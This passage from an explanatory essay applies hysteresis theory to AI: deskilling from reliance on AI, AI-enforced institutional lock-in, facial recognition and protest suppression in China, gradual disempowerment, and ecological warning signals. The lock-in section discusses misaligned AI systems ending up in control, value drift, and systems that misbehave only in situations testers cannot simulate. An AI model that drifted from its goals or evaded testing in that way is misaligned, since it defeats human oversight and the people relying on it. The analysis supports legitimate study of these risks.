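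Meng and Chen have far more data, 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 investment managers between 2013 and 2024. Large managers' portfolios became slightly more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.089 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. The holdings don't show whether managers can still invest without AI. The simulation's rate of skill loss, 0.02 per period, comes from research on memory. If each period is one trading day, as the equations suggest, full reliance on AI would double the variance of a manager's errors in about 35 trading days. That seems very fast for an experienced investor, and the estimate that the return would take more than 15 years depends on this rate.

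### Would mandatory practice help?

The obvious remedy is to make people do some of their work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated this with 100 people over 200 time steps, for an AI at 90% of expert performance:

| Share of work without AI | Capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper emphasises that requiring one day in five without AI preserves 92% more capability than having no requirement, but the population's capability still falls from 0.8 to less than a third of the full level. Unplanned interruptions have a similar effect. Capability ended at 0.35 when the AI failed 25% of the time, compared with 0.13 when it never failed.

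These figures depend heavily on the learning rule. If people practised one day in five and delegated everything else, skill would settle at about 29% under Lambiotte's rule but below 1% under Park and colleagues', given the same rates of learning and forgetting. Park and colleagues' simulations give a higher figure than that, partly because the simulated AI can do only about 70% of the work, so people also practise on the rest. It would be worth measuring how much practice a particular skill needs before setting a quota.

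Practice could also make a later return easier. In Lambiotte's model with ρ = 0.4, an AI user who practised one day in five would keep a skill of 0.2. A holdout starting from that level would average 0.43 instead of 0.29, which raises the return threshold by the same amount, ignoring the output lost on practice days. For a population where skills adapt about as fast as people switch, Frigerio and colleagues' formula implies that hysteresis would disappear if AI users kept about 47% of an expert's skill.

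Which measure is useful depends on whether people are already dependent on AI. Lambiotte expects tools that keep users mentally engaged to slow the erosion of skill, so a bargain would have to last longer to make people dependent. But if skill still eventually fell to zero, the return threshold would stay the same. Once people are dependent, training for those who want to stop is more promising because it speeds up relearning. In Battu's model, limiting AI use alone may do nothing by that stage, and people need enough training to lift their ability back over the hilltop.

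Firms may not give workers enough practice at working without AI unless there is outside pressure. Battu points out that a firm gains all of AI's immediate benefit but only part of the future value of its workers' abilities; the rest goes to other employers and the public. Such pressure has a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended in 2013 that airlines let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Pilots can do this because their aircraft still have manual controls, but an office that has removed its manual procedures would have to rebuild them before its staff could practise.

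## Could AI enforcement put reversal out of reach?

An office whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI can still retrain them, because nobody is trying to prevent the retraining. But if AI systems also enforced the rules people live under, they could block attempts to change those rules.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed argument that such an arrangement could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal, from protecting democracy to upholding a religion, for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

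Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is technically feasible. They leave open how likely it is and suggest that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never change. The institution would have to preserve its goal, act on it faithfully and prevent others from disrupting it. The researchers regard the arguments that it could preserve its goal and prevent disruption as solid, but are less certain that it could act faithfully. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by halting all change.

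### Preserving a goal

Past rulers could leave only written instructions, which their successors had to interpret. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that understood the institution's goal and consult it about cases the founders never imagined. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

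Keeping several copies protects the stored mind from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in any year, independently of the others, and that machines repair the damaged copies every year by following the majority. The goal is then lost only if more than half of the copies fail in the same year:

| Copies | Chance of loss per year | Average time until loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
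| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion years |
| 21 | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If a software flaw shared by every copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying them all each year, the average time until all were lost could not exceed 10,000 years, however many copies there were. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that large accidents can damage many parts of a system at once, and propose storing copies far apart, eventually on other planets. Distance protects against earthquakes and meteorites, but less well against a shared design flaw. Copying also preserves any mistake the founders made in describing their goal.

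### Acting on the goal faithfully

The alignment problem is how to reliably give advanced AI systems the goals their designers intend, and nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would need only human-level AI, could use slow and expensive methods because it had no competitors, and could accept goals that were merely close to the intended ones. If people failed to solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues would expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control, which would not restore ordinary politics.

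A well-aligned system might still change as it learned. One built to protect democracy, for example, would have to apply the idea to societies unlike any its founders knew, and its understanding of democracy might shift. To guard against this, the institution could run an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions, or give several copies different accounts of the same case and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. A very cautious institution could ban any research or philosophy that might unsettle its values.

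These safeguards have limits. An unchanged copy still has to learn about the new world before judging it, and the learning might change the copy. Testers can also miss a system that misbehaves only in situations they cannot simulate. An institution that banned new ideas might fail to cope with a new threat. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) quotes Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself.

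Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources it wanted to. They add that careful moral reflection might lead very different institutions to similar conclusions. If so, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in a wide variety of values.

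### Preventing disruption

Finnveden and colleagues assume here that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or police joined a coup or declined to stop one. Loyal automated forces would remove that danger. Natural disasters would also be less of a threat to AI systems than to people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power in the meantime.

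The institution could also watch anyone who might try to overthrow it. At the extreme, it could assign one AI system to each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, which is six to seven times the average income per person worldwide. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at those rates, the annual cost would be between about $300 and $15,000.

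They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to an attack that a decentralised one would survive.

### How enforcement affects the way back

Nobody has measured a return threshold for an order enforced by AI, so the following application of hysteresis theory is an analysis rather than a finding.

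Imagine 100 people living under a set of rules, with the same thresholds as the villagers in the boycott. Ten always defy the rules in public, ten never do, and the other 80 join in if at least 40 people did so the week before. Defiance can again settle at either 10 people or 90. Suppose the order collapses if defiance settles at 80 or more. The variable that changes is the standard of living, which starts at 100. Each point it falls lowers the threshold of the 80 undecided by one.

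| Enforcement | Extra people who must defy the rules in one week | Standard of living at which the order collapses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 |
| Police detain the ten who always defy the rules | 40 | 60 |
| Penalties raise the threshold of the 80 from 40 to 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 60 | 40 |

Detention reduces the number of people able to attempt a return, and penalties reduce the number willing to. Both measures lower the return threshold and raise the barrier a sudden protest has to overcome. If penalties raised the threshold of the 80 above 90, defiance would die out even after a week in which all 80 had taken part. The alternative state would then no longer exist at the original standard of living.

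Enforcement can also reduce noise. Suppose the standard of living stays at 100, there are no detentions or extra penalties, and each of the 80 people sometimes defies the rules on impulse. If 30 happen to do so in the same week, the order collapses.

| Chance that a person acts on impulse in a given week | Average wait for a collapse |
|---|---|
| 20% | 86 years |
| 15% | 27,000 years |
| 10% | 350 million years |

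A moderate reduction lengthens the wait enormously, as halving the noise did in the murky lake. But these figures are based on the assumption that people act independently. A famine or a police killing could bring 30 people onto the streets at once, even if they rarely acted on impulse.

A government can also remove a lever altogether. If machines do the policing and AI generates the government's income, the order may survive even when 90 people defy it. The standard of living would still affect how many people protested, but their protests would no longer threaten the government.

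Most of these changes make an order practically irreversible. It can still be reversed if people can act together, an outside power can intervene, or whoever commands the enforcing systems can switch them off. Even if no human could command those systems, the order would be metastable, because a rare fault might end it.

The change is strictly irreversible only if something needed to reverse it is lost for good. For instance, humans might die out, all records of an earlier culture might disappear, or spacecraft might carry the order to galaxies that no later signal could reach. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, though they consider this far more than stability would require. AI enforcement could cause such losses or stop people from preventing them, but it is not strictly irreversible in itself.

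### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control concerns much simpler technology than AGI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines local police use of facial recognition in China. Its data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

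Police bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the three months after local unrest. In the year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

Places with more unrest buy more AI, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot influence. They asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. A one standard deviation increase in police AI (a typical difference between places) reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras reduced it by half or more. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other government departments.

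The last result makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply had both more technology and less unrest. But the researchers could not assign AI to places at random, and the margin of error for AI alone runs from almost no effect to an effect of about a half.

In the example of the 100 people, cutting impulsive defiance from 20% to 15% lengthened the wait from 86 years to 27,000. Those numbers can't be applied to China, where protesters influence one another and a single large crisis may matter more than many small protests. The study suggests that AI can reduce the effect of random shocks on unrest, but it doesn't show whether unrest would return if the police gave up the technology. Beraja and colleagues also caution that their findings do not mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

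They also found a feedback between control and innovation. Within two years of winning a first police contract awarded after local unrest, firms had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Better products may in turn give the police more control. But if AI reduces unrest, the police have one less reason to buy more of it, so the feedback does not have to keep growing.

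Surveillance may also change how governments treat people who are not protesting. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu found that Chinese counties with digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government able to identify its opponents has less need to win everyone else's goodwill. Preference falsification, which can make a regime look stronger than it is, would then protect people planning a revolt less well.

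### Who holds the lever?

A ruler can sometimes easily change a political order that nobody else can change. MacAskill therefore finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. In some of the cases MacAskill considers central, the people in power could change society but never will. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by defining lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. On their definition, a feature can be locked in even if someone still has the power to change it.

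Much depends on whom or what the enforcing systems obey:

| The enforcing AI obeys | Can the ruler change the order? | Can citizens change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | Yes | Only by persuading the ruler |
| Election results | Only by winning elections | Yes |
| A fixed text | No | No |

A fixed text could also come from an agreement rather than a dictator. MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree to align all their military and police AI with a treaty, after checking each other's systems. Both would lose the power to break the treaty, and they might want this because it would help them avoid a war. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability could be good, for example if an institution protected basic rights while leaving everything else open to voting or moral reflection.

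If the systems obey a ruler, the order may depend on how long that ruler lives. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. The historical evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a much longer life would help them only if AI also dealt with those other causes.

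A ruler might not need surveillance. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose designers could choose their preferences. If a ruler had them designed to approve of the regime, they would have no hidden opposition for a poll or protest to reveal. In the example, the 80 undecided people would become people who never defy the rules.

Carvalho argues that keeping AI under human control does not settle who controls those humans. Throughout history, elites have needed other people as workers and soldiers. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have less reason to support public education or democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this change a "phase transition" rather than a local shock, but presents it as an extreme possibility, not the most likely outcome.

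### Would rivals or chance end the order first?

A government could lock in its rule without perfect control from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government uses each period in power to prepare for a longer one. It might first secure 10 years, then use them to secure another 20, then 40 and so on.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government will eventually lose power, but it has a 35% chance of keeping power through the first ten periods, which together last more than 10,000 years.

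Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could eliminate many causes of political change, including ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge of what its people are doing. Competition between societies is harder to eliminate, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad by enemies that also have advanced technology.

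Karnofsky sees several ways military competition could still end. The first country to develop very advanced AI might gain such a large lead that nobody could challenge it. The major powers might divide up space and agree not to attack one another, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill points out that if defence remained easier, whoever settled a star system first could keep it indefinitely, even without a world government.

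Continued competition might not keep the future open either. Karnofsky suggests it might fill the galaxy with whichever beings were most productive and aggressive. No single government would be safe, but the overall outcome would still be fairly predictable. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid the problem of rivals by assuming a dominant institution, though they accept that an alien civilisation could be strong enough to end it.

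Both works also argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society can enter it at any point but may never get out. If the chance of entering such a state were 0.1% a year, the chance of entering it within 1,000 years would be 63%.

This argument depends on how hard the state is to leave. If societies also had a 1% chance of leaving it each year, they would spend only about 9% of the time locked in. If the chance of leaving were 0.001%, that would rise to 99%. The argument therefore cannot show that lock-in would last, because that is one of its premises.

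MacAskill isn't confident that any particular lock-in event will happen, but he expects events this century to resolve about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be. Karnofsky regards lock-in as a real possibility but is "far from confident" in his reasoning about it. Neither writer could draw on data about how long AI-enforced institutions last, because no such institution has existed.

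### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

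Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources and therefore depends less on its citizens. If citizens' taxes provide 90% of a government's income and half of the taxpayers refuse to pay, the government loses 45% of its income. If AI companies provide 90% instead, the same refusal costs it only 5%. People still control whether they pay, but refusing puts much less pressure on the government.

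Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area could cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money lobbying against worker protections. Attempts to help could also create problems. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs, they would depend on it for income when it no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". For this to involve hysteresis, the feedback would have to be strong enough to sustain the new state after the original cause had weakened, but they do not estimate its strength. With a loop gain below 1, the further losses would die out. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question. They believe people can still intervene, but say that nobody yet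 has a concrete and plausible plan.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedbacks that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the process. People who lose work or status may organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Institutions also differ between countries, so the same technology need not lead to the same outcome everywhere. The European Union's stronger social protections, for example, might soften the effects of job losses.

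This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control everywhere without resisting. It is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since machine-breaking did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička acknowledges that its direct effects were often short-lived. Strikes are also most powerful while employers still need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make later protests less effective. Differences between countries could preserve an alternative for others to copy, unless competition forced every country to replace people with AI.

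Jedlička also expects resistance to AI to provoke opposition. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a bloc to defend it. The conflict could make AI's role harder to reverse, even if it began as an attempt to limit that role.

### Accumulating harms

Gradual disempowerment is mainly about the loss of influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers how smaller harms from AI could add up until they pass critical thresholds. In Jedlička's summary of the scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken society until a series of events causes an irreversible collapse.

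This resembles the grazing model, in which rising pressure shrank the basin of attraction while most of the vegetation remained. A society could likewise seem to be coping while the shock needed to tip it became smaller. But the resemblance does not show that society has such a threshold, or that removing the harms would not restore it.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar scenario into three claims:

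- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- Together, they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will cause or amount to a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Bales argues that these claims are plausible enough to deserve attention, not that such a catastrophe is inevitable. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. Unlike Finnveden and colleagues, Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, so no ruler would have the power to reverse the change. Recovery would depend on many governments and companies acting together. They might fail to do so even if all of them would benefit, like the users of the murky lake who could not sustain a coalition.

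Interaction alone does not establish hysteresis. Suppose disinformation makes a cyberattack more damaging because people no longer trust official advice. The two together do more harm than they would separately, but the harm might disappear once both stopped. Showing that the damage was hard to reverse would also require evidence that something prevented trust or institutions from recovering.

### When AI repeats people's beliefs back to them

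Beliefs could become entrenched without any enforcement. Language models learn from what people write, and people adopt some of what the models produce and write more text for later models to learn from. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues suggest that this loop could reduce the diversity of beliefs and lock in false ones. They tested the idea using simulations and records of real ChatGPT conversations, in which diversity fell suddenly after the release of new versions of the model and stayed lower. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but changes in who used ChatGPT, or what they used it for, could have contributed.

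Beliefs can become less diverse without becoming locked in. Suppose a model always gives the average of people's beliefs, and each new version moves everyone a fifth of the way towards its answer. After ten versions, the differences between people have shrunk to 11% of their original size, but the average has not moved. The average behaves like the ball on a flat plain in Blanchard and Summers's unemployment model, so an equal push in the opposite direction would undo any shift in it.

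If people also learn from evidence outside the loop, a shared error gradually fades. If each round removes 1% of the remaining error, half of the original error is left after 69 rounds. That would be slow recovery, not hysteresis. The error would persist only if people stopped collecting independent evidence or stopped learning from it.

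## How should people act when the return threshold is unknown?

Nobody has measured a return threshold for reliance on AI or for an order that AI enforces, and few lakes have a well-established one either. People still have to decide how hard to push such systems. They can watch for signs that a system is about to tip, pull back quickly if it does, or put off a decision until they know more.

### What a healthy system cannot reveal

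The clear lake with *b* = 0.52 tips when its phosphorus reaches 0.31. Its return threshold of 0.020 depends on how much phosphorus the sediment releases when the water holds about 0.96, a level the clear lake never approaches. Suppose the sediment released 5% more than in the lake equation whenever phosphorus was above 0.5. Even perfect measurements of the clear lake would not detect the difference, and the lake would tip at the same inflow. But the return threshold would fall below zero, so no cut in inflow could clear the water.

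Information about the return threshold has to come from similar systems that have already tipped, from experiments on part of the system, or from the system itself after it tips. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, observe that in the lake models developed up to then, parameter estimates became most reliable only after the lake had crossed the threshold. Even after a system tips, the wait for information about its return can be long. Northwest Atlantic cod collapsed in the 1990s, and *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* reports few signs of recovery after 30 years of a fishing ban.

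### Warning signals

Measurements of a healthy system can reveal more about the tipping threshold. As a clear lake approaches that threshold, a little extra phosphorus increases recycling almost as much as it increases loss, so the lake takes longer to get rid of the extra. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* notes that mathematicians can prove that this slowing occurs for a broad class of tipping points.

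Slower recovery leaves two traces in ordinary data. The effects of successive shocks pile up, which raises the variance, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements). For the lake with *b* = 0.52, which tips at an inflow of 0.0735, the equation gives:

| Inflow | Phosphorus | Time for a small disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation over one time unit | Variance compared with the first row |
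|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.070 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 2.9 |
| 0.073 | 0.28 | 20 | 0.97 | 7.8 |

Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, used slowing recovery to predict the dilution factor at which a yeast population would collapse. A higher dilution factor means that more cells die. They reduced populations to various densities at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, measured how fast the yeast grew back, and extrapolated to estimate that recovery would stop at 1,582. The yeast survived at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, so the forecast fell within the right range, although a model fitted to the data put the threshold at about 1,505.

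At a dilution factor of 1,400, the method predicted that the yeast would settle at 57,500 cells per microlitre but die out if pushed below the hilltop, at 24,800. Most warning signals cannot locate the hilltop because they rely on small natural fluctuations near the bottom of the valley. Ghadami and colleagues had to disturb the yeast much more strongly, which would be dangerous in a district's only lake because, unlike a yeast culture, it cannot be replaced.

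### A test on a whole lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), by Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, describes an attempt to tip the food web of a small lake while watching for warning signals. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass bred, producing about 1,300 young in 2009, and the small fish declined. By August 2010, the small fish were about as numerous as those in a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated and that the researchers left alone for comparison.

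Sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. In the summer of 2009, the variance in chlorophyll rose well above that in the neighbouring lake and its autocorrelation came close to 1, more than a year before the food web finished changing.

This is good evidence that the signals can appear outside a laboratory, but they appeared when the change was already under way. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped it. They describe their conditions as ideal because they made the change slowly, sampled very often and had a second lake for comparison. Few fishery managers have all three, and there is no comparison society in which AI use stays fixed.

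### When warnings fail

A system can slow down without approaching a point of no return. For example, the lake with *b* = 0.68 has no hysteresis but recovers very slowly where its response is steepest. Ghadami and colleagues confirm that most of the usual signals appear before both kinds of change, so an alarm does not show how hard the change would be to reverse. Carpenter and colleagues add that outside shocks, such as unusual weather, can cause false alarms.

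False alarms matter most when real shifts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lakes are about to tip, and a warning signal appears in 80% of those and in 10% of the others. The signal would correctly flag 40 lakes and wrongly flag 95.

Signals can also be missing when a system does tip. Carpenter and colleagues list several reasons, including inaccurate measurements and a lever that moves too fast. *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries* cites work showing that variance may fall before a shift instead of rising. A large shock can also tip a system without warning. With *b* = 0.52 and a steady inflow of 0.05, the clear lake rests at 0.13 and its hilltop is at 0.58. A flood that washed in enough phosphorus to push the lake past 0.58 would turn it murky, even though its recovery time had not changed beforehand.

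Even a correct warning may come too late. Contamin and Ellison simulated Lake Mendota with a model that includes phosphorus in the surrounding soil. Managers who could act rapidly and intensively needed at least 20 years' warning to reduce the chance of a shift below 5%, and the warning time required grew exponentially as the response became slower or weaker. Farmland was the hardest source to control because the soil kept leaking phosphorus long after farmers stopped adding it. A study of Wisconsin's sport fisheries reached a similar conclusion. Its co-author Stephen Carpenter told Environmental Protection (*Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?*, 2009) that signals come early enough for a swift response but not for a delayed one.

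### Would a good model do better?

People who understand how a system works can fit a model to the data instead of relying on general signals. Singh and colleagues tested four statistical methods of doing this, known as data-model fusion, on a simulated lake. The lake lost phosphorus at a rate of 0.42, so once phosphorus passed 0.54, no cut in inflow could clear the lake. Pollution rose every 20 years, and the lake passed that point in year 45.

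The test made the task easier by giving each method the correct equation, so the methods had to learn only the lake's properties and its initial phosphorus. But all four started from an optimistic guess, with a loss rate of 0.62 and a recycling exponent of 4 instead of 2. A lake with those values would clear if pollution stopped, so the guess was wrong about whether stopping pollution would be enough, which is what people would most need to know.

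The methods' estimates improved fastest just as the lake was tipping. Two methods gave a weak but correct warning from early on, while another's estimate of the danger fell for the first two decades. By year 45, the better methods gave a high probability that the lake would turn murky, but no method's average probability reached 100%.

In a second run, pollution stayed low and the lake stayed clear. None of the methods identified the lake's properties, because many different lakes would have produced the same data, but they correctly showed that the lake was safe at that level of pollution. Singh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between learning about a system and preventing an irreversible shift. People can stay safe without knowing where the threshold is, but only if they forgo whatever they would gain by going closer to it.

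### Crossing a threshold briefly

When conditions pass the tipping threshold, the old stable state disappears, but the system takes time to move away from where it was. If people bring conditions back across that threshold soon enough, the old state reappears while the system is still close enough to settle into it, so they don't have to go as far back as the return threshold.

*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, with an assumed tipping point of 4 °C of global warming. In one scenario, warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The circulation collapsed from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres per second and did not recover. In another, warming peaked at 6 °C but settled at 1.5 °C within 1,150 years. The circulation weakened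 and then recovered.

A system escapes tipping, approximately, if

overshoot / margin < 16 × (τ / t)²

The overshoot is how far the lever goes beyond the tipping threshold at its peak, and the margin is how far below the threshold it finally settles. *t* is the time spent above the threshold. τ is the system's recovery time, or how long a small disturbance takes to shrink by about 63% once the lever has settled. Because *t* is squared, staying above the threshold twice as long is safe only if the overshoot is a quarter as large.

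If the inflow to the clear lake with *b* = 0.52 rises to 0.080 and then settles at 0.050, the overshoot is 0.0065, the margin is 0.0235 and τ is 3.6, so the inflow can stay above the threshold for about 28 time units. A version of the rule in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017), by Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, uses the lake's behaviour at the threshold and gives about 34 time units.

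Slow systems allow much longer overshoots. In the 2021 study, the ice cap and the ocean circulation could survive warming above their thresholds for centuries, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon only for years or decades. The faster systems therefore limit how high warming can safely peak, while the slower ones limit where it can safely settle, because they tend to have lower thresholds. Lambiotte finds that a temporary AI bargain creates lasting dependence only if it lasts long enough, so a short one is another example of a safe overshoot.

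People can estimate the recovery time from autocorrelation before the lever reaches the threshold, which can help them judge how long they would have. But they also need to know where the threshold is, and Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues took theirs from uncertain expert estimates. The rule also assumes that the lever rises and falls smoothly and that there are no random shocks, which can tip a system even if the lever never crosses the threshold. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) show that when a slow system tips, it may push a faster one beyond its threshold only temporarily, and they derive a similar condition for the faster one to avoid tipping.

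An overshoot is also safe only if people can quickly reverse whatever caused it. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues warn that existing technology may not be able to cool the climate as fast as some of their scenarios require. Steven Lade, a researcher who commented on the study in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), worried that readers could mistake it for permission to put off climate action for a century. A government could easily make the same mistake with AI if it relied on being able to restrict the technology later, when companies and voters might depend on it and oppose the restriction.

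### What is waiting worth?

Arrow and Fisher argued for delaying the logging of a redwood forest, and the French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in 1974. This reasoning applies to public decisions in which nobody knows how hard it would be to return to the earlier state.

Suppose a city is considering replacing its benefits office with an AI system. The system would save 10 in the first period. In the second, it would be equally likely to bring a gain of 20 or do damage worth 30. By then, the city will have learned from other cities' experience which outcome to expect.

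If the city adopts the system now and can never go back, the expected value is 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5, which is better than the 0 from never adopting it. If the city waits and adopts the system only if it works well elsewhere, it gives up the first period's savings, but the expected value rises to ½ × 20 = 10.

If the city can reverse its decision at a cost *R* of less than 30, it would do so whenever the system turned out badly. Adopting now is then worth 20 − R/2, which is more than waiting if *R* is below 20:

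| Situation | Adopt now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal is impossible | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| Reversal costs 24 | 8 | 10 | Wait |
| Reversal costs 8 | 16 | 10 | Adopt now |
| Reversal is impossible, and delay causes a permanent loss of 7 | 5 | 3 | Adopt now |

In the last row, some families might lose their homes because the existing office pays them too late. Delay then also does irreversible harm, so the possibility of a bad outcome from AI is no longer enough to justify waiting.

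When the return threshold is unknown, the calculation has to include the chance that reversal is possible. If reversal would cost 8 but might be impossible, adopting now is better only if that chance exceeds about 45%. The city therefore needs some evidence about whether it could reverse the decision, but it doesn't need to know the exact threshold.

Keeping a way back open can also be worthwhile. If retaining the old procedures and having staff practise them guaranteed that reversal would cost no more than 8, adopting now would be worth 16 minus the cost of upkeep. If upkeep cost less than 6, adopting now would be better than waiting.

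The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime, and the city would learn nothing if no other city tried the system. It could instead run a pilot in a tenth of its offices, for a first-period saving of 1. If the pilot went well, all the offices would adopt the system. If it went badly, the damage would be 3, even if the pilot offices could never go back. The pilot's expected value is 1 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 3 = 9.5, almost as much as waiting for evidence from elsewhere.

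This assumes that a pilot shows what would happen at full scale, which is doubtful for a system with a threshold. Staff in the pilot offices can get help from colleagues who still work by hand, but not once every office has switched. So even if the city easily reversed the pilot, that would be weak evidence that it could reverse full adoption.

### Proposed thresholds for AI

Some researchers want to identify dangerous thresholds for AI before society reaches them. In *Silicon Boundaries*, a report from the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) adapt the idea of planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on human pressure on the environment. They define a Silicon Boundary as a threshold at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. They argue that crossing one may lead to tipping points from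 which society cannot recover.

The report names nine categories of boundary, including political stability, mental health and financial stability, but gives no thresholds. One of its diagrams shows a 1.5 °C limit for global warming but question marks for screen time and computing power. According to the project's web page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, there are now 45 individual boundaries, and work on usable thresholds is under way.

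The definition also combines the point at which costs exceed benefits with a tipping threshold, though the two need not coincide. The first depends on what people value, and the second on how the system behaves. In the model of Mäler and colleagues, communities that care little about clean water do best to let their lake tip. A technology could also do more harm than good without there being any tipping threshold, and the harm might end as soon as people stopped using it. Finding a Silicon Boundary would therefore not show how far AI use would have to fall before society recovered.

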